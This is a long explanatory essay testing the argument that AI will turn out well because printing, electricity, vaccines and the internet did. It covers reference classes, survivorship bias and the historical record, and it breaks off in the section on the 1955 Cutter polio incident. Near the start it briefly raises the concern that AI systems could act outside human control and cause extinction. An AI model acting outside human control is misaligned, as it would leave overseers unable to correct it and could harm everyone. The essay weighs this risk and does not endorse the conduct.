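# Past technologies as evidence about AI, and the problem of survivorship

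## What is the argument from past technologies?

The track-record argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably turn out well because earlier transformative technologies did. People who make it usually have in mind printing, electricity, vaccines or the internet. Each alarmed some people when it arrived and changed daily life, and hardly anyone now wants to be rid of it. Several are what economists call general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Economists commonly put AI in the same group.

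The argument is nearly always a reply to people who worry about AI. Some of them expect AI to take their jobs. Others, including AI researchers, think that AI systems could come to act outside human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. One objection to the argument applies only to the fear of extinction. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to write its history, so anyone who looks back will find no human extinction in the record, however great the danger was. How much this objection weakens the argument depends on what the argument claims, and people who appeal to history make different claims.

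### Premises and conclusion

Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives the argument in compact form. AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, Schlott grants, "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Earlier transformative technologies made people's lives better.
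2. AI resembles those technologies in whatever made them turn out well.
3. So AI will probably make people's lives better.

Schlott states the first premise outright but only implies the second, by remarking that history is a helpful guide for times that can "feel" unprecedented. If the novelty of AI is only a feeling, and earlier generations had the same feeling about their own machines, then their experience applies to AI, but it may not apply if the novelty is real.

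Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* makes the argument from nine past scares, chosen with help from Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would weaken memory. Scholars warned that cheap printed books would corrupt morals. Cyclists in the 1890s heard that they would develop a disfiguring "bicycle face". Critics expected the telegraph to destroy leisure and the Kodak camera to destroy privacy. Later scares concerned radio, television, video games and the internet. Each time, according to the article, people worried, adapted and ended up better off. The writer allows that AI could be different, but thinks anyone placing a bet should notice that the historical record is "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided".

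The summary is roughly fair to the nine cases, though one reader commented beneath the essay that the last three are still destroying families and culture. But hardly any of the nine fears were about people dying, let alone everyone dying. People also still use nearly everything on the list, and the telegraph gave way only to the telephone and the internet, which do its job better. The list omits asbestos, leaded petrol and nerve gas, which were also new technologies once.

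### Three versions

The simplest version of the argument is that past technologies had good results. Schlott makes this claim, as does Adam Thierer, author of *Permissionless Innovation*. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), the broadcaster John Stossel quotes Thierer as saying history shows that technology "has been a friend of humanity". The economist Michael Strain, in *The fear of AI*, sees good reason to believe that AI will improve human welfare, as all earlier general-purpose technologies did. Others make a narrower claim. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn't Panic About AI* is about employment, and its main example is the English textile industry. The spinning jenny and the mechanical loom displaced hand workers in the early nineteenth century, but cloth became cheaper, people on middle incomes bought much more of it, and the industry eventually employed far more people than before.

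If this good-results version holds and AI is relevantly similar to past technologies, AI is likely to leave people better off on balance. Some people could still end up worse off, just as the weavers who lost their livelihoods were often not the people who later found work in the mills. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* starts from the premise that most inventions brought both good and bad results, which is easier to defend but much less reassuring. From this, it advises dealing with a technology's actual effects rather than with broad fears of the technology itself.

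Another version of the argument concerns the people who issue warnings. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, holds that an overblown existential panic has accompanied every new technology. In one example, newspapers covering the first electronic computers in the 1940s warned that "the controlled monster" might soon become "the monster in control" and reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". Stossel adds the prediction that automation would bring 15 percent unemployment. The investor Marc Andreessen, writing for his firm a16z, likewise dismisses killer robots as something from the movies.

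Even if the false-alarm version were entirely true, it would show less about AI than its users suppose. It would show that alarm is worthless as evidence, because people raise it about everything. Someone who feared AI only because others did would lose that reason for fear but gain no reason for confidence. And some people's worries rest on arguments about how AI systems work, and a history of bad predictions has no bearing on those arguments.

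In the remaining version of the argument, past technologies spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. Electric wiring killed people, but cities and insurers had years to write rules for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relies on a related premise. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks experts' arguments about AI risk into numbered steps, records it as the claim that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs.

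The adaptation version is the most useful of the three because it offers a cause as well as a pattern. We can check whether that cause applies to AI by asking how fast AI spreads and whether its failures leave time for repair. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, argues in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that the speed and scale of AI make the printing press and the Industrial Revolution poor guides to it, and that the analogies create a false sense of security. Even if she is wrong about speed, adaptation depends on learning from failures, so it can protect people against harms that happen gradually or repeatedly. A slow start helps with a failure that can't be reversed only if people see the danger coming.

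### Two conclusions

The three versions are used to support two different conclusions: that AI will bring net benefits, and that AI will not cause human extinction. Strain distinguishes between the two kinds of concern. He notes that people have typically worried about what economists call marginal effects, such as whether workers without degrees will find it slightly harder to get jobs, whereas some experts now predict that AI could wipe out civilization. But his own reassurance is a forecast about welfare.

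Stossel's column shows how easily one question turns into the other. He opens with protesters shouting that AI will kill everyone, and grants that this is possible but says specialists think it unlikely. Then he turns to cooling water (data centers accounted for 0.04 percent of US water use in 2024), electricity prices and jobs. He may be right about all of these, but they don't bear on whether AI will kill everyone.

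Extinction is the worst way AI could fail to bring net benefits, so evidence for net benefits is also evidence against extinction, but only up to a limit. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI will bring net benefits is therefore committed only to an extinction probability of at most 10 percent. That is consistent with a 5 percent chance that everyone dies, which most people would find intolerable. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand this way would require being 99.9 percent sure of net benefits, and nine technologies that turned out well cannot justify that much confidence.

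Figures for wages, literacy or life expectancy describe how a technology usually turns out. The fear of extinction is about a rare outcome, and a technology with a small chance of causing it could do well on all those measures until it happened.

### What a frequency can show

Another weakness of the false-alarm version is that it counts only one kind of mistake. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Lessons of History* that people in the past have also been sure something was safe when it was not. His *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) begins by imagining scientists who tell the head of a US agency that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm to civilians, but who cannot put a number on the risk. Tokson argues that policymakers should address such risks now, despite the uncertainty.

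A reference class is the group of past cases used to judge a new one. The base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred in that group, and it gives a starting estimate for the new case. Evidence about the new case then raises or lowers that estimate. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

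Take an invented reference class of 100 past technologies, of which 10 did grave harm. Experts gave serious warnings about some of them.

| | Did grave harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious warnings | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No serious warnings | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate of grave harm is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Now a new technology comes along and experts warn about it. Warnings preceded 80 percent of the harmful technologies (8 of 10) and 20 percent of the others (18 of 90), so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says:

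odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

That gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. The top row of the table gives the same answer directly: 8 out of 26.

In this invented world, 18 of the 26 warnings were false alarms, so people who worry about technology are usually wrong. A warning nevertheless triples the probability of grave harm, because warnings are more common for technologies that go on to do grave harm than for those that don't. You can't tell this from a list of false alarms, however long, since they all come from one cell of the table. Tokson's misplaced confidence belongs to another cell, which holds the two technologies that did grave harm without serious warnings.

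Suppose instead that the strongest form of the false-alarm version is right, and warnings are equally common before harmful and harmless technologies. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the estimate stays at 10 percent rather than falling to zero.

The argument depends heavily on the base rate of catastrophe, which in turn depends on which technologies are included in the reference class. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible and global side effects, to the Industrial Revolution for its reorganization of labour, and to the fifty years of computing that led from the personal computer to the internet and the mobile phone. Someone who uses only the computing comparison will start from a very low rate of catastrophe, unlike someone who uses the nuclear one. Bayes' theorem can't determine which comparison is right. *Making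 AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the public disagreement over AI's future to contrasting beliefs about history and technological change, which is roughly what one would expect if the two sides were using different reference classes.

### Missing cases

The table also assumes that all 100 technologies have been counted. If some are missing from the count, and harmful ones are missing more often, the base rate of harm that goes into the calculation is too low.

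The standard illustration of survivorship comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked at Columbia University for the US military during the Second World War. Bombers were returning from raids with holes in them. The holes showed where a bomber could be hit and still fly home, so the places with the most holes were not necessarily the ones that most needed extra armour. Suppose that enemy fire hits 100 bombers in the engine and another 100 in the fuselage, and brings down 60 of those with engine hits but only 5 of those with fuselage hits. Mechanics will count 40 damaged engines and 95 damaged fuselages, so engines will seem to need less protection than fuselages even though engine hits are far more dangerous. Wald worked out how to estimate the danger of a hit on each part from the damage on the aircraft that returned. His method required knowing how many bombers had been lost and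 making an assumption about how hits would be spread over an aircraft if none were lost.

The mistake he avoided is called survivorship bias, which means treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. Two such filters keep people today from seeing the full history of technology, and discussions of AI tend to treat them as one.

One filter is that people remember and keep using the technologies that worked, and drop many of those that did not. Someone asked to name the great inventions will mention printing and electricity, and will think of leaded petrol, if at all, as a pollution scandal. This makes the record look better than it was, so it mainly affects the claim that technologies bring net benefits. It is a common problem, and historians can correct it by adding the failures back to the record, because those failures left documents, lawsuits and medical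 records.

The other filter is the existence of observers, since people can look back only from a world in which nothing has killed everyone. This filter barely affects the claim about benefits, because survivors could have looked back on a string of technologies that made life worse. But it guarantees a count of zero human extinctions, which is the one entry that matters for the other conclusion. Historical records cannot correct that count. Wald could allow for the missing bombers because the military knew how many had taken off, but nobody has a list of worlds like this one in which a technology ended the species. This effect, which hides certain catastrophes from anyone who could look back, is called the anthropic shadow. Philosophers disagree about whether it gives survivors any reason to think the danger is greater than it looks.

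## What did printing and electricity do, how soon, and for whom?

Printing and electricity passed both filters, since people still use them and are alive to write about them. Historians therefore have good records for checking the first premise of the track-record argument, that such technologies made people's lives better. The premise doesn't specify which people benefited or how long they had to wait. Neither a printing press nor a generator could have killed everyone, so the two cases are relevant mainly to the milder conclusion, that AI will bring net benefits.

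### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The hardest part was casting the letters, which required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony. The recipe was a trade secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. Until then, the technology spread through printers who moved to new places. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, most of whom had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and many went from town to town looking for a backer. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Even so, 205 European cities had acquired a press by 1500, and the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds.

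These figures come from Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), a study of whether printing made cities more prosperous. Economists who looked for its effect on the productivity or income of whole countries had found none, perhaps because books were such a small part of the economy. Dittmar thought the benefits might be local. Merchants learned to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep double-entry accounts from printed manuals, and printers' workshops brought scholars and craftsmen together. Books were heavy, easily damaged by damp and expensive to move, so people in printing cities had much better access to them. Hardly any income figures survive for individual cities, so he used population growth as a sign of prosperity, reasoning that people moved where they could find work.

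His main result is that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities, but his estimates vary a good deal with the method of comparison.

The simpler method compares 495 cities and adjusts for their size, access to the sea and navigable rivers, universities, political status and the security of property in their region. By 1600, a city with an early press was about 21 percent larger than a comparable city without one. The two groups had grown at about the same rate between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect, which counts against the suspicion that printers simply settled in cities that were already growing faster.

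Printers might still have chosen cities whose promise had not yet shown in the population figures. To address this, Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects growth only by affecting whether a city gets a press. Printers carried the technique outwards from Mainz, so nearer cities were more likely to have a press by 1500. Nearer cities did not grow noticeably faster before Gutenberg, but they did in the century after 1500. If distance mattered only because of printing, that extra growth can be attributed to printing. By this method, Dittmar estimated that an early press made a city nearly 80 percent larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been.

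If a city of 10,000 people in 1500 would have grown to 13,000 by 1600 without a press, its 1600 population with one would have been about 15,700 by the first method and about 23,200 by the second. The second estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent margin of error runs from about 13,200 to about 41,000, so the press may have had almost no effect or may have tripled the population the city would otherwise have reached.

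The second method also requires Mainz to be special. Dittmar tested this by substituting distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, still doubts that Mainz was special in the way the method requires. By 1480 more than 120 cities in a dozen present-day countries had presses, so distance from Mainz can hardly have kept printing out of a city as late as 1500.

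Zhao adds that because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, distance from almost any point on a map will seem to predict almost anything that varies across it. She simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one random point, then tested whether distance from a different random point appeared to matter. The effect was statistically significant 94 percent of the time. Her paper is an unpublished draft, mostly about Wittenberg and the spread of Protestantism. It doesn't show that printing had no effect on cities, but it is a good reason not to rely on the larger of the two estimates.

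The smaller estimate has a weakness too, because presses went to towns with particular skills. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini found in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely than others to have a press by 1500. They attribute this to both machines needing people who could build and repair fine mechanisms. Such people may have helped a town grow whether or not it printed books.

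Printing probably made cities grow, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much. Ports seem to have gained most. Among the cities with the fullest population records, ports with an early press grew much faster than ports without one, while other cities with an early press grew little or no faster than those without. However, only 16 ports in that group had an early press. Population is also an imperfect guide to how well people lived. Towns of the time had more deaths than births and grew only because people kept moving in, so someone who left a village for a thriving port may well have earned more but died sooner.

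### The Reformation and the religious wars

Much of the early presses' output was religious, and the Catholic Church was one of their biggest customers. It ordered indulgences, works of popular piety and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. In 1517 Martin Luther began publicly attacking Church abuses. By 1520 he had written 30 publications, which sold more than 300,000 copies.

Historians have long disagreed about whether printing caused the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who thought printing was very important, called the idea ridiculous. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested it with city records, again using distance from Mainz. He found that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. An earlier working version, Rubin (2012), put the difference at 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29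 in 1600. Rubin took the decline to mean that presses helped the Reformation arrive, but that other factors, such as politics, mattered more to whether it lasted.

Since the result relies on distance from Mainz, Zhao's objection also applies here. She also shows that a town had little need for its own press. Luther's writings usually crossed the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mostly German-speaking states in central Europe, within a year. Printers produced some ten million pamphlets between 1518 and 1530, and people who couldn't read could hear them read aloud. If so, having a local press mattered less than Rubin's figures suggest. But printing as a whole may have mattered more, because a comparison between towns misses any effect that reached all of them.

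The link between the Reformation and the wars that followed is less direct. Catholic and Protestant forces fought in France, the Netherlands and Germany for much of the next 130 years, and the last and worst of these conflicts, the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, killed millions. Dittmar argues that it was not simply bad luck that the wars struck printing cities, since the Reformation had depended on print. In what are now Germany and the Netherlands, cities with early presses grew more slowly than other cities between 1500 and 1800. Leiden, later the home of a famous publishing house, lost a third of its people when Spanish forces besieged it in the 1570s.

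Still, the wars also grew out of quarrels between dynasties and between princes and the emperor, and Europeans did not need printing to fight over religion. The followers of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus fought a long war against Catholic armies that ended in 1434, before Gutenberg had printed anything. Protestantism did take hold more often in towns with presses, so it is reasonable to treat printing as one cause of the religious division. But nobody can work out how many of the dead would have lived without printing, because there is no Europe without it to compare with the real one.

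### Witch trials

Printing had a more direct connection with witch trials, because printers sold a manual for holding them. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. People had believed in witches for centuries before that, but the authorities had mostly left suspected witches alone. In the fifteenth century a few theologians and inquisitors developed the theory that witches belonged to an organized conspiracy with the devil. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, set out the theory in the *Malleus Maleficarum* of 1487 and told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict suspects. He endorsed torture and hearsay, which courts ordinarily restricted. Printers published thirteen more editions by 1520.

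Sociologists have compared the dates and places of these editions with those of the first recorded witch trials in 553 towns in and around the Holy Roman Empire. About a quarter of the towns held at least one trial. A town was more likely to hold its first trial if printers had issued the book nearby in the previous ten years, or if neighbouring towns had recently held trials. The researchers accounted for other common explanations for witch-hunting, including religious warfare, weather that could ruin a harvest, and the strength of local government.

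The researchers could not find out who bought the book, so they used closeness to a town that printed it as a proxy for reading it, but other ideas and rumours travelled the same roads. The trials may also have increased sales of the book, since printers reissued books that sold, and a second run of editions began in 1574, when witch-hunting was already on the rise. Even so, the book explained how to conduct a trial and judges later conducted trials that way, so it is hard to believe that it had no influence. Printing spread an existing theory from a small circle of clerics to the town officials who had the power to act on it.

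### Did printing democratize knowledge?

Supporters of AI often say that the printing press democratized knowledge and that AI will do something similar. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025), a historian of art and books, calls this a slogan presented as history and raises three objections. First, the press needed paper, roads and boats, as well as people who could already read, since no businessman would have invested a fortune in a product without customers. Second, democratization means giving more people a political voice, whereas printers made a commodity cheaper. Third, printed words are not the same as knowledge, since much of what printers sold was rubbish.

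The first complaint fits the evidence about where presses went. Printers looked for towns with money and readers, and the urban middle classes bought most of the books. The second is partly about the meaning of "democratize". People often use it loosely to mean "make affordable", and in that sense the claim has support, because the price of books fell by two-thirds. Some poor people benefited too. Dittmar describes Thomas Platter, who wandered Europe penniless, started school at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for his books, and became a professor and printer.

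But the slogan also depends on the assumption that cheaper text leaves people better informed, and Drimmer's third complaint is strongest against that assumption. The same presses could produce an arithmetic textbook or the *Malleus*. We can't tell from a fall in the price of books which ones people read, or whether they were wiser afterwards.

### Electricity in the factory

Electricity is a stronger example for the track-record argument, since few people doubt that it made life better, though it took a long time to do so. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity, the amount produced from given labour and capital. American companies had been buying computers for years by the late 1980s, but economists could see little improvement. David pointed out that the same thing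 had happened with the dynamo, or electric generator.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Because power was hard to send over a distance, owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine and put each one where the shaft could reach it, whether or not that suited the order of the work. All the belts moved whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were in use.

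Inventors had made practical light bulbs by 1879, and companies opened generating stations in New York and London soon afterwards. Yet business showed little sign of an electrical revolution in 1900, according to a History News Network account of David's argument. In 1899 electric lighting had reached about 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories.

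Many of the owners who did switch began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts, belts and building. This produced almost no measurable gain, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The next arrangement was group drive, in which each of several motors turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. That wasted less power, and a foreman could stop one group without stopping the whole factory, but the machines still had to stand in rows beneath a shaft.

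The large gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. With no shafts to hold up, builders could make lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, and could move or add machines without rebuilding everything else. Much of the improvement came from redesigning the factory in these ways, which the new motors made possible.

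Most owners waited to redesign their factories until they needed a new plant, because the old buildings still worked and the savings on belts didn't justify replacing them. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design for unit drive, and electricity had to become cheap enough to be worth buying. Around 1920, some forty years after the first generating stations, factories became more than half electrified, and manufacturing productivity then rose sharply. Growth in motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity between the 1910s and the 1920s.

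A statistical match of that kind can't prove that motors caused the acceleration, but we know in detail how they would have caused it, which we don't for printing. Other transitions need not take forty years, though. David stresses in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, that such transitions depend heavily on circumstances and earlier choices. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that the gains from steam came only after 1830, while computers brought gains faster than any earlier technology of this kind, which may mean that societies are getting better at reorganizing themselves.

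### Shocks, fires and safety rules

Electricity killed people long before it raised productivity. In the 1880s, companies strung high-voltage lines for street lighting, often poorly insulated, on the same poles as telegraph and telephone wires. In October 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a lunchtime crowd. Within months, city work crews were cutting down dangerous lines.

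The other danger was fire, because bad wiring overheated inside walls and ceilings. Fire insurers had to pay for the damage, so they had a strong reason to prevent it. British engineers published their first wiring rules in 1882, when public electricity supply had barely begun. American insurers and engineers wrote rules too, but by 1895 the country had five competing sets, and wiring that met one set could violate another. National organizations met to agree on a single set, which they published in 1897 as the National Electrical Code.

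Wiring rules were of limited use if the lamps and switches were dangerous, so someone also had to test the products. Insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory in the city, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers submitted equipment, the laboratory tried to make it fail, and insurers and inspectors could ask for equipment that had passed.

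The effect of the codes and tests is hard to separate from that of better equipment, since the two improved together. But the history fits the adaptation version of the track-record argument well. Each accident was small enough for everyone else to survive and learn from, similar accidents kept happening, and insurers lost money until the accidents stopped. The learning also took a very long time. Ground-fault interrupters cut off the current in a fraction of a second when it starts to leak, possibly through a person. The American code began to require them in homes only in the 1970s, about ninety years after the first public generating stations, and people kept dying in the meantime.

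### Who gained, and when

Electricity reached some people much later than others. In the mid-1930s, nearly nine in ten city homes in the United States had it, compared with about one in ten farms. Power companies saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few scattered customers, and most farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending money for the lines in 1935. Hundreds of millions of people in other countries still have no electricity.

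The textile industry of early industrial Britain, which City Journal uses as a success story, fits the track-record argument less well. When the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s, demand for cloth and weavers' wages rose. Then the power loom mechanized weaving. By the time Friedrich Engels described Manchester in the 1840s, hand-loom weavers were working up to 18 hours a day for collapsing pay, as Kishtainy recounts.

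The economic historian Robert Allen found a similar pattern among British workers as a whole, and named it "Engels' pause". Output per worker rose for decades while wages adjusted for the cost of living hardly moved.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In the first period, workers' pay rose by about 0.2 percent a year, which few of them would have noticed. In the second, pay grew faster than output and closed most of the gap that had opened between them. Someone who started work at 20 in 1780 would have been 80 when pay began to keep pace with output.

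Historians disagree about these numbers, mostly because they disagree about prices. Allen relied on wage and price series compiled by Charles Feinstein, who concluded that workers' living standards improved very little before the middle of the nineteenth century. Gregory Clark built a different price index and found that real wages rose a good deal faster. Allen then re-examined the prices and got results close to Feinstein's. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. If they were right, the pause was much shorter, but they still dated the large gains to after 1820, more than fifty years after the spinning jenny.

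Machines, war and rapid population growth all contributed to low pay. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which raised prices. But a wage index leaves out much of what made these years hard, such as longer hours, child labour and disease in crowded towns. It is also an average, so wages could rise 12 percent nationally while some weavers lost their trade.

Kishtainy uses the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to explain the change after the pause. A machine that takes over a task reduces demand for the people who used to do it. But a technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, which raises demand for labour. The first effect dominated in early industrial Britain. The second became stronger later, when electricity and other new technologies created work for telephone operators, engineers and machine technicians.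 The second effect is not guaranteed to outweigh the first, or to do so quickly. Real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century, and Acemoglu and Restrepo blame this partly on innovation aimed at automating old tasks instead of creating new ones.

So the first premise of the track-record argument is true of printing and electricity if "people" means everyone who has lived since. Hardly anyone today would choose to live without books or electric power, despite the doubts about Mainz and Victorian price indexes. The premise is much less certain if "people" means those alive when the technology arrived. Some of them gained early, like the merchants who bought printed arithmetics. Others died in witch trials or were electrocuted, and many hand-loom weavers did not live to see wages recover.

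The harms could also come sooner than the benefits. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity made their factories much more productive, but a badly insulated wire could kill someone the day it was installed. If AI spreads faster than electricity did, people may not have to wait forty years for the gains, but they will also have less time to write the rules. Anyone who wants to know what AI will do for people now living should look at the first few decades of these technologies, which people who make the track-record argument usually skip.

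## What made vaccines safe, and what has the internet done?

Electricity became safer through rules that followed accidents, but nobody can say how much each rule helped. Vaccines show the same process in more detail, because officials recorded who received which batch and who fell ill afterwards. They also provide the best numbers for the track-record argument. The internet is harder to judge because the World Wide Web has been open to the public for only about thirty-five years, and researchers still disagree about some of its main effects.

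### From variolation to the end of smallpox

Variola major, the only known form of smallpox before the twentieth century, killed between 5 and 25 percent of the people who caught it and occasionally more, according to *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*. Survivors were sometimes left blind or disfigured, but they did not catch it again. To give healthy people the same protection, by the tenth century people in China were blowing ground scabs into their nostrils, and people in India were putting infected material into their skin. The practice, called variolation, reached Europe in the eighteenth century. It gave people real smallpox, usually a mild case, and 0.5 to 2 percent of them died, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*.

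Whether variolation made a person safer depended on how likely they were to catch smallpox anyway. If variolation killed 1 percent of the people who had it and smallpox killed 20 percent, anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of catching smallpox was safer having the procedure. But a variolated person could also infect others. According to the same review, variolation probably killed more people in Europe than natural infection did. That is hard to believe given the two death rates, unless variolated people started many outbreaks.

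Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, found a way to avoid both dangers. In May 1796 he inoculated eight-year-old James Phipps with pus from a milkmaid who had cowpox, a mild disease. Six weeks later he deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox, and Phipps stayed well. *Thank You, Edward. Merci, Louis* (DiMaio, 2016) points out that others had tried cowpox before Jenner. No ethics committee would approve his experiment today, but it tested the vaccine directly against the disease it was meant to prevent.

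The last natural case of smallpox came 181 years later, in Somalia in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) had begun a global campaign in 1959, with disappointing results, and a better-funded one at the end of 1966. Smallpox was an unusually good target because it infected only humans and its rash was easy to recognize, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. WHO announced in 1980 that the disease was gone. By the usual estimate, smallpox killed about two million people in 1967. At that rate it would have killed more than 90 million since 1980, though ordinary vaccination would surely have prevented many of those deaths.

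The best general estimate of lives saved by vaccines comes from *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, which excludes smallpox but covers 14 other diseases in the WHO's childhood vaccination programme, which began in 1974. The researchers modelled how many more people would have died if nobody had received those vaccines. They estimated that the vaccines prevented 154 million deaths, 146 million of them among children under five, and accounted for 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality.

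These totals depend on models because nobody can observe a world without vaccines. A narrower study, *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens*, drew on 16 research groups and covered 98 poorer countries. It estimated that vaccines averted 37 million deaths between 2000 and 2019, with a plausible range of 30 to 48 million. That is about 1.9 million a year, compared with about 3 million a year in the broader study, a reasonable difference given that the narrower study covered fewer diseases and countries. Even if both estimates were double the true figures, the benefit would far exceed every known harm from vaccines.

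### Contaminated batches

Vaccines did cause harm, though. The early ones were risky because their makers took material from infected animals or people and injected it into someone else. In 1901, doctors in St Louis treated diphtheria with a serum that the city made from horses' blood. One horse, Jim, caught tetanus, and the city should have destroyed his serum, but somebody bottled it by mistake and thirteen children died. The same autumn, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in Camden, New Jersey.

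Congress responded by passing the Biologics Control Act of 1902 in less than thirteen weeks. *CBER Vision* (2002), a history of this work from the US Food and Drug Administration, quotes the health officer of Washington, DC, who told the House of Representatives that inspecting the finished product could never be enough and that inspectors had to control the places where companies made it. The act gave a federal laboratory the power to set standards and license manufacturers.

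The first remedy did not always work. In 1942, 28,000 American servicemen developed jaundice after receiving a yellow fever vaccine that contained human blood serum, and a hundred people died. Scientists at a government laboratory traced the illness to a virus in the serum and found that ultraviolet light seemed to kill it. Regulators made the light treatment compulsory for blood plasma in 1949, but within a few years the same laboratory found that treated plasma could still transmit hepatitis. Better protection came decades later, when scientists could test blood for the viruses themselves.

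### The Cutter incident

Polio infected almost 60,000 people in the United States in 1952 (Gavi, *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*). Jonas Salk's vaccine used poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, so the body would learn to recognize the virus without becoming infected. In 1954, 1.8 million children took part in what *Lessons from the Salk Polio Vaccine* (Juskewitch, Tapia and Windebank, 2010) calls the largest clinical trial in history. The vaccine proved safe and 60 to 90 percent effective. On April 12, 1955, the government licensed several companies to sell it.

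During the trial, three laboratories repeated every safety test, and each manufacturer had to show that it could make safe vaccine consistently. To get a commercial licence, a company only had to submit written protocols for production and testing. Over the next two weeks, the government released about 40 batches. Some of the vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, contained live poliovirus.

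*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the case, describes several failures that combined. Manufacturers did not fully understand how formaldehyde killed the virus. They used an extremely virulent strain for one of the three types of polio in the vaccine. Their tests were poor at finding small amounts of live virus. A seemingly trivial switch to glass filters made matters much worse, probably because the new filters let through clumps of cell debris that shielded the virus inside from formaldehyde.

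The tests can miss live virus partly because they sample so little of the vaccine. Suppose a company makes 400 litres, enough for 400,000 injections of one millilitre, and one live virus particle survives in every 10 litres. About 40 children would receive live virus, but a technician who tests half a litre has only about a 5 percent chance of finding any.

Cutter had found live virus in several other batches and thrown them away. No rule required the company to report this, so the government didn't learn that a process meant to kill all the virus kept failing. In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had injected monkeys with Cutter's vaccine and seen them become paralysed, but her superiors did not stop the licensing.

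### How investigators found the source

On April 25, health officials heard that a vaccinated person had polio, and the next day they heard of five more. All six had received Cutter's vaccine. On April 27 the government asked the company to recall it, and Cutter did so immediately.

The timing of the six cases, among hundreds of thousands of injections, suggested that they were not a coincidence. Children caught polio every year, but there was little natural polio in April, as Neal Nathanson, one of the investigators, recalled in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, and the six had fallen ill soon after vaccination. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall report in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* that some epidemiologists predicted from these few cases that 100 to 500 vaccinated children would develop polio. By that October, 79 had developed it.

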